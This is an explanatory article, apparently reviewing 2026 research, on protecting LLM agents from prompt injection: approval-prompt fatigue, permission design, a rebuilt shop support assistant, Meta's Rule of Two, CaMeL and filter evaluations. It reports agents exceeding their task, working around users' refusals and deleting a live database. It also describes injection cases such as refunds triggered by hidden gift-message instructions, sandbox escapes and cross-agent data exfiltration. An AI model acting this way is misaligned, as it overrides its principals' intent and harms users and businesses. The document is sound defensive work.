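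Real users may do worse than these volunteers. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and a session lasted only about 20 minutes. The researchers also made sure the summaries were correct. When they tested the software that would have to produce them, it detected 89.2 percent of violations and missed about one in nine.

### What practitioners check, and when they stop

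Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Practitioners mostly learn what an agent does from the changes and records it leaves. In the survey, 74 percent reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67 percent checked its logs or displayed reasoning. Interviewees were much less sure how an agent decides when to ask permission, where their data goes, or what several agents are doing in the background. Almost three-quarters of survey respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63 percent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

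Reviewing the changes is a good way to catch faulty code, but users have to decide whether to give approval before there are any changes to review.

Practitioners use rules of thumb. They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77 percent) and at requests they didn't expect (64 percent). They are more willing to approve a request when the agent works in an isolated environment or the request has a clear limit, and less willing when it doesn't fit the task. Many would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62 percent) or full control of the machine (56 percent).

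These rules are sensible, but the one favoring read-only access has a gap. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to grant it, and it can't delete a file, but the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated began with the agent reading a public bug report, a step most users would have approved without hesitation.

Users' attention to permission requests also fades, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Only 48 percent of respondents said they read the requests carefully. A third skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Another had three hours to deliver some work and didn't plan to read anything.

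Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 percent of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how many of the harmful requests users approve, which is what matters. If 93 percent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve exactly that share. Still, at that rate users say yes about 13 times for each no, which might make saying yes a habit.

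Too many approval prompts can weaken other protections as well. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox and offer to run a command outside it when the sandbox blocks legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

Wu and colleagues found approval fatigue among careful developers too. They asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type this way. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

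The headline figure includes both developers who often approve web searches without close review and those who do the same for reading passwords. By type of action, the share who often skipped close review ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, some of this is reasonable because a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look.

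Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Of the 147 who knew of at least one, 70 percent often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because the survey took place at a single time and the habit may have come first. A developer who approves freely gives her agent more chances to do something worrying, and may know about concerning practices because she has seen them in her own work. Workload could also matter, since someone under pressure on a large project might both hear more about incidents and have less time for approval prompts. The link could also arise because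 some people tick more boxes in any survey. Other developers may be watching the agent's work instead of checking each prompt. In the survey, 57 percent watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users both approve automatically and interrupt more often.

The result still counts against the idea that warnings alone will fix the problem, since most developers who knew about the risks often skipped close review of something. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Attack*, found the same among people who had deliberately given up approval prompts. They surveyed 112 software engineers, researchers and students, 64 of whom used auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking at each step. Of these, 49 understood the risks, and 44 of the 49 said they would or might keep using it, often for convenience. The exact share means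 little, because the 44 include people who answered "maybe" and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks. But warning these users again would probably change few minds.

### What the user allowed and what the user meant

A user can read a request carefully, approve it, and still get something she didn't want. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it also changed others. The agent went beyond the task without exceeding its permissions, because the permissions didn't describe the task.

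Refusals have a similar problem. Another interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Users often want an agent to find another route, for example if it can finish the job without a password. But a refusal can mean "not this command" or "not this outcome", and most approval prompts have one button for both.

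Suppose a manager at the shop refuses an 80-pound refund on a coat. The assistant could then issue two 40-pound refunds, neither of which needs her approval. She meant that the customer shouldn't get the money, but the application recorded only that the refund call she refused shouldn't run.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals. If a tired user has clicked "allow" fifty times, a program that treats those clicks as her preference will keep repeating her worst decisions.

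### Ordinary users and rules set in advance

Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, whose users are unusually expert. They can often read a command, and many keep earlier versions of their files. A customer using a shop's assistant has neither advantage. But "refund 30 pounds to your card" is far easier to understand than code, and a customer who uses the assistant twice a year won't tire of its approval requests. So it isn't obvious that ordinary users would make worse decisions.

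Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants had to approve each action. For others, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user. The remaining participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

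| Method | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People's own rules blocked the least, even though people can think calmly when they set them before the agent starts. The gap with approving every action was about 20 percentage points after adjustment and held up under a strict statistical correction. The gap with model review was about 14 points and did not hold up.

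The rules did little because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still got prompts for those actions, and they usually approved them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The clearest case is private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked every unwanted reading of bank records and messages without stopping any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

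Yan can't explain why this group approved so readily. It could be partly because the most cautious people chose "never" and so got fewer prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group blocked less even counting the "never" rules.

Model review detected all seven overreach actions and passed them to the user, but people still approved 46 percent of them. When the last step is an approval prompt, detecting a bad action doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped.

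Not every approval was a mistake. Of the participants asked to approve every action, 88 percent let the assistant overreach by calling the airport to confirm a flight, and many people might be glad of that call. The 35 percent in the same group who let it permanently delete an old work timesheet are harder to defend. Participants may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own files, since nothing real was at stake. But Yan's assistant described every action honestly, and an attacker could get more approvals by disguising harmful actions.

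Participants felt in control under all three methods, so a developer who asks users whether they feel safe with the prompts will learn little about whether the prompts protect them.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The best case for approval is that developers use it badly, and that it would work better if prompts were rare, specific and limited to irreversible actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that follows this approach. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where an agent could alter its own permissions by changing its settings.

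Of the three parts of this advice, being specific has the best support. Hossain and colleagues' participants approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw exact details and history. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes also approved several risky types of action more carefully, though this is only a correlation.

Concentrating on irreversible actions makes sense because a user can correct other mistakes later. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40 percent of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover involved permanent loss. The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so one review at the end can replace many prompts. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Holding back changes doesn't help with a leaked password, though, so the system still asks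 before an agent opens sensitive files.

The idea that approval works better when prompts are rare has the weakest support. Practitioners report that repetition wears them down, and research on security warnings has found the same effect. But in Yan's study, participants who got 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who got 18. Eighteen prompts in one short session may be too few to tire anyone. If so, the study is weak evidence about developers who get hundreds a week.

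Even a good approval prompt only reduces the risk. Suppose an injection gets past the model in 2 percent of attempts, and users then approve unsafe requests as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did. With the short description, 1.1 percent of attempts would succeed, and with the best version about 0.5 percent. That is a real improvement, but an attacker can try again and can word the injection so that the resulting request looks routine.

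The shop could usefully ask a manager to approve large refunds. When the attacker hides instructions in a gift message to get his 200 pounds back, the application could show her, before paying, that the customer asked only about delivery but the assistant is trying to refund 200 pounds to the buyer's card. She would easily notice the mismatch. Ordinary code should take the customer's question, the amount and the card from the shop's own records, because a model that has followed the gift message might also describe the refund misleadingly. The payment system should then accept only the exact refund that the manager approved. She will probably read every request if there are three a day, but at three hundred a day the shop would be relying on her to catch attacks much as it used to rely on the model.

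## How can an application stay safe when the model does not follow instructions?

A developer who stops relying on the model to follow instructions can design the application by asking what it could do if an attacker chose the model's next output word for word. She can answer this by reading her own code, and the answer doesn't change when a provider releases a new model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential result it can produce before another independent decision has to take place. For the shop's original assistant, that is whatever the service account allows.

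### Rebuilding the support assistant

The shop's developer can shrink that effect in four steps and keep the same model.

She starts with identity. The look-up tool still takes an order number from the model, but the code takes the customer's identity from the login session, which the model can't alter:

`SELECT price, date, status FROM orders WHERE number = ? AND customer = ?`

If the customer mistypes the order number, or an attacker chooses it, the query returns the order only if it belongs to her. To write this line, the developer has to decide whether an order belongs to the buyer, the recipient of a gift, or a woman whose husband paid with her card. Even if the developer decides badly, the application will give the same answer every time.

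Next she moves the refund limit into code. When the model requests a refund, the code adds it to any earlier refunds on the same order. It refuses the request if the total exceeds the price of the order, and otherwise sends it to a manager if the total exceeds 50 pounds. It pays only when the logged-in customer is the buyer, and only to the card that paid for the order. If a customer asks for two refunds of 40 pounds on one coat, the second now goes to a manager because it brings the total to 80. The gift-message attack fails because the acquaintance who asks about delivery isn't the buyer.

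The developer removes the address argument from the email tool. The code sends every message to the address on the customer's account, and the assistant has no tool for changing that address. A pasted letter of complaint may still lead the model to write an email, but the email will go to the customer herself. The application also shows the model's replies as plain text, without images or links. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who tricks a customer into entering a prompt that makes a support chatbot leak her data through a link or an image.

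Finally, each tool gets its own credential. The look-up tool can read orders but not change them, the refund tool can only request refunds, and the email tool can only send messages. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and one resource, with a separate permission check at the resource itself. The shop's database would then refuse a query for another customer's order even if the look-up code had a bug. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies complete mediation, a rule from 1975 under which a system checks every access and not only the first. If the shop suspends an account during a conversation, the next refund call should fail.

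| What the model does | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a stranger's order | Returns the stranger's details | Finds nothing |
| Requests 5,000 pounds for a 30-pound kettle | Pays | Refuses |
| Requests 80 pounds for a coat | Pays | Asks a manager |
| Tries to email order details to a second address | Sends them | Has no way to specify the address |
| Refunds a 20-pound jug when the customer only asked about the policy | Pays | Still pays |
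| Invents a 90-day return period | Shows the answer | Still shows the answer |

The improvements depend on correct code. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding assistant Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that harmless-looking commands on an approved list did something else. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking. In OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the agent's output could redefine the limits of its sandbox. A check should therefore rely on information the model can't write, such as the login session and payment records.

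False answers are the hardest of the remaining failures to prevent. Code can display the official return policy next to the model's reply, but it can't check every sentence the model writes about every product. An unwanted refund for the jug is easier to prevent because the application can ask the customer to confirm it, and she will decline if she didn't want one.

A dishonest customer would confirm, and she can still talk the model into refunding up to 50 pounds on each of her own orders. If 15 attempts give her a 2 percent chance of success in total, the rate for the best model on the Gray Swan test, trying for the largest automatic refund would gain her about 1 pound on average, compared with 100 pounds when she could ask for 5,000. But she can keep trying, so the shop should assume she will eventually get the whole 50 and add a limit per customer.

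An action can also stay within limits on amounts and still fall outside the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription about to lapse and renews it. The company may allow the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract.

### Privileges that depend on who wrote the text

The order query above leaves out gift messages and warehouse notes because of a rule that David C passes on from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't give a random outsider access to its internal tools, so a model that reads email from random outsiders shouldn't have that access either.

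The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, but it is strict. A conversation usually contains text from several people, and a cautious developer would allow only what every one of them could do. With Pᵢ as the set of actions open to the i-th author, that is

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Suppose a customer is allowed to claim a refund on her kettle, but the friend who wrote its gift message is not. If the message enters the conversation, the developer has to remove the refund tool, because the model might follow instructions in the message. To keep the tool, the developer can have a separate model call, without tools, read the message and send its answer straight to the customer's screen. The main assistant then can't discuss the message afterwards, because it never sees it.

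Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser version that a team can apply on a whiteboard. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these three within a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

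Meta's example is an email assistant that starts with all three properties. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it where there is no private data. She can restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

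The shop's assistant has all three properties, because any customer may be hostile, order data is private and refunds move money. A strict reading would require a manager to approve every refund. The developer's code checks ownership and amounts but can't tell whether a customer deserves the money, so it is debatable whether it counts as the other reliable check. The shop is therefore choosing to accept some risk when it issues small refunds automatically.

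The Rule of Two also permits some dangerous designs. Replit's agent deleted a live database without reading any hostile text, so an agent that can access sensitive systems and change state could have done the same damage even if it never processed untrusted input. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege. It also warns that users may confirm requests blindly, and experiments on approval prompts have confirmed that this happens.

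### Six patterns and what each one gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose six design patterns for narrower agents. Each pattern limits what the agent can do, so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action after the agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent can no longer do |
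|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list through the user's message | Handle requests the developer didn't foresee, or reason about results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | Choose new steps because of what it finds |
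| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document | Use details that don't fit the restricted answer |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees untrusted text; a model without tools reads it and stores the result under a name | Falsify the stored result | React to what the text says |
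| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify data that the program uses | Rewrite the program halfway through |
| Context-minimization | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the first choice of action | Respond to details in the user's wording |

Map-reduce suits David C's example of a recruitment system. If a separate model call scores each CV, a candidate's hidden instruction can raise his own score but can't lower anyone else's. The attack then has much the same effect as exaggerating his experience, which is an older problem.

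For a furniture shop's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action-selector and context-minimization patterns. They find a filter that blocks off-topic questions too weak, because an attacker can put a question about furniture and a forbidden request in the same message. They assume that the chatbot looks up only internal information, with no product reviews. A shop whose order records contain gift messages can't make that assumption and would also need to isolate those messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

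### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known version of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

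1. A privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, without seeing the email.
2. The program fetches the email.
3. The program passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to be in the format of an email address.
4. The program calls the email tool with that address.
5. Before the call goes through, CaMeL's interpreter, the ordinary code that runs the program, checks it against a security policy.

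The plan exists before any untrusted text arrives, so an instruction in the email can't add a step. But it could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's own dual LLM design from 2023 had this weakness, and CaMeL addresses it by tracking where every value came from. In simplified form, if the program calculates z from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

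The address comes from the email, so it is untrusted too. The policy might let the assistant write to known addresses but require it to ask the user before writing to any other. CaMeL gives each value a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from and can also list who may read it.

At the shop, a policy could require the refund amount to come from the price field and never from a note. A gift message that asks for 5,000 pounds would then have no effect on the amount, but it might still affect whether a refund happens. If the program has a step that refunds any order whose record mentions a fault, a message that claims a fault can trigger that step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering, because untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing steps run.

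CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop. A hostile customer would instruct the privileged model directly, so the shop would still have to write its 50-pound limit as a policy. Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not fully solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with such policies himself.

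### What later tests found

According to the CaMeL paper, the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while the data they read contains planted instructions. Later tests confirm most of the security benefit but also show that the system makes agents much less useful.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL in teams of agents, where one agent hands out work to others. Across five models, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks without attacks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This drop may therefore shrink as models improve. One of the researchers also worked on CaMeL, but the study reports its drawbacks as well as its benefits.

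Most of the security gain from CaMeL came from two older models. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

Every attack that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a planted instruction sat in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge then pasted a summary into its request to a third agent, which took the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, and no attack in the test succeeded after that. Developers who connect individually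 protected agents can't assume that the whole system is protected.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports an even larger drop. On its newly generated cases, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but agents using it completed only 27.5 percent of their tasks.

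A fixed plan could limit an agent even more in real work than on the AgentDojo benchmark, where only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed plan fails when a tool has changed or a component is missing, and that an agent debugging software can't know in advance which files it will need. The paper proposes letting agents revise their plans, with a check on each revision, but this again gives untrusted data a way to influence the plan.

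### The case for better models, filters and prompts

Given these drawbacks, a developer can reasonably ask whether measures with fewer drawbacks would be enough. The provider trains the model, so training requires nothing extra from the developer, and each new model may resist more attacks. A filter or a better prompt also leaves the agent free to change its plan.

Several results support her. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the PromptArmor filter let 7.5 percent of attacks through, somewhat more than CaMeL, but agents using it completed 90 percent of their tasks. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which would fit a test of 40 cases, so the security difference may be only two attacks. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports a filter that leaves agents nearly as useful and fast as with no defence, though the figures come from the filter's own developers. *ToolFence* (2026) found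 CaMeL significantly slower than prompts or filters. In *INFUSE* (2026), a specially trained model resisted attacks measurably better, while two system-level controls gave no clear benefit. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations, for agents that run commands.

Other results show that simple defenses can disrupt ordinary tasks or give little protection. Ma and colleagues found that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent succeeded once attackers adapted them. Adaptive attackers had beaten earlier filters in much the same way. *CapLite* (2026) tested repeating the user's request in the prompt. Across eight small models, this lowered the attack success rate only from 16.9 to 13.0 percent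 and used about two and a half times as many tokens.

Some system-level defences reduce task completion less than CaMeL does. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and ROPE, which restrict an agent's tool calls according to the user's request, lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 points. Some of these researchers also designed ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation.

Whether strict isolation is worth its price depends on the cost of one failure. Suppose it makes the assistant fail in an extra 13.4 percent of conversations, and a member of staff then takes over at a cost of 4 pounds each. That is about 54 pence per conversation. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, and that the model follows 2 percent of attacks. The isolation pays for itself only if a single failure costs more than

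0.134 × 4 / (0.0001 × 0.02) = 268,000 pounds

In the rebuilt shop, one failure costs at most 50 pounds, so a filter and a well-trained model are the better choice for what remains. If an agent can read a hospital's patient records, the cost of one failure might well exceed the threshold. The attack rate is the least certain number in this estimate, because attackers prefer targets that offer them more to gain. If one conversation in 100 contained an attack, the threshold would fall to 2,680 pounds.

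This comparison applies to keeping untrusted text away from the model's plan, which causes most of the loss in usefulness. The shop's checks on identity, amounts and recipients cause almost none by comparison. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that giving a booking assistant only the user's own access shouldn't make it less useful. An honest customer will never notice that the shop's assistant can't refund someone else's order. The developer should write these checks first, whichever model or filter she chooses, because they reduce the cost of a failure to 50 pounds.

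Training, filters and prompts then help with problems the checks can't detect, such as false answers and undeserved small refunds. They also reduce the number of hostile calls that reach the code, which may have bugs. Xiang and colleagues suggest giving security models narrower tasks, such as judging a proposed change of plan from a few structured fields. This exposes them to much less hostile text than if they read everything.

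Deterministic checks also help developers detect attacks. David C notes that an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of one. In the original shop, a request for someone else's order looked like any other successful lookup, but in the rebuilt shop it fails and the developer can log it. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that can't tolerate the risk that remains after these measures.

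### Are developers adopting these designs?

The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Help Net Security, summarising OWASP's review of agent security, reports that the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two dominate practitioners' thinking about design. This suggests that many practitioners know these ideas, but it doesn't show how many have built them into a product. Some of the teams interviewed at IBM already gave agents only their users' permissions, and other developers had fixed their agents' steps in advance, often to make them more reliable.

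Providers and researchers now favour such designs. In its guide, OpenAI tells companies that "Instructions alone are a weak defense" and that policies should block unsafe changes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) and OWASP both recommend enforcing security boundaries in application code. The paper also recommends that, until those safeguards are in place, only trusted internal staff use AI systems that handle sensitive operations.

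Developers might hold back from using these defenses for several reasons. CaMeL needs a full description of what every tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable performance, and they ran their tests without security policies, which a developer would also have to write. Meta admits that some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, don't fit the Rule of Two well, because asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Zhang, Su and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or switch off security that gets in their way.

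Another obstacle is that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well, according to David C. He compares it to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and became rare in websites after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Agent frameworks could similarly take the customer's identity from the login session by default.
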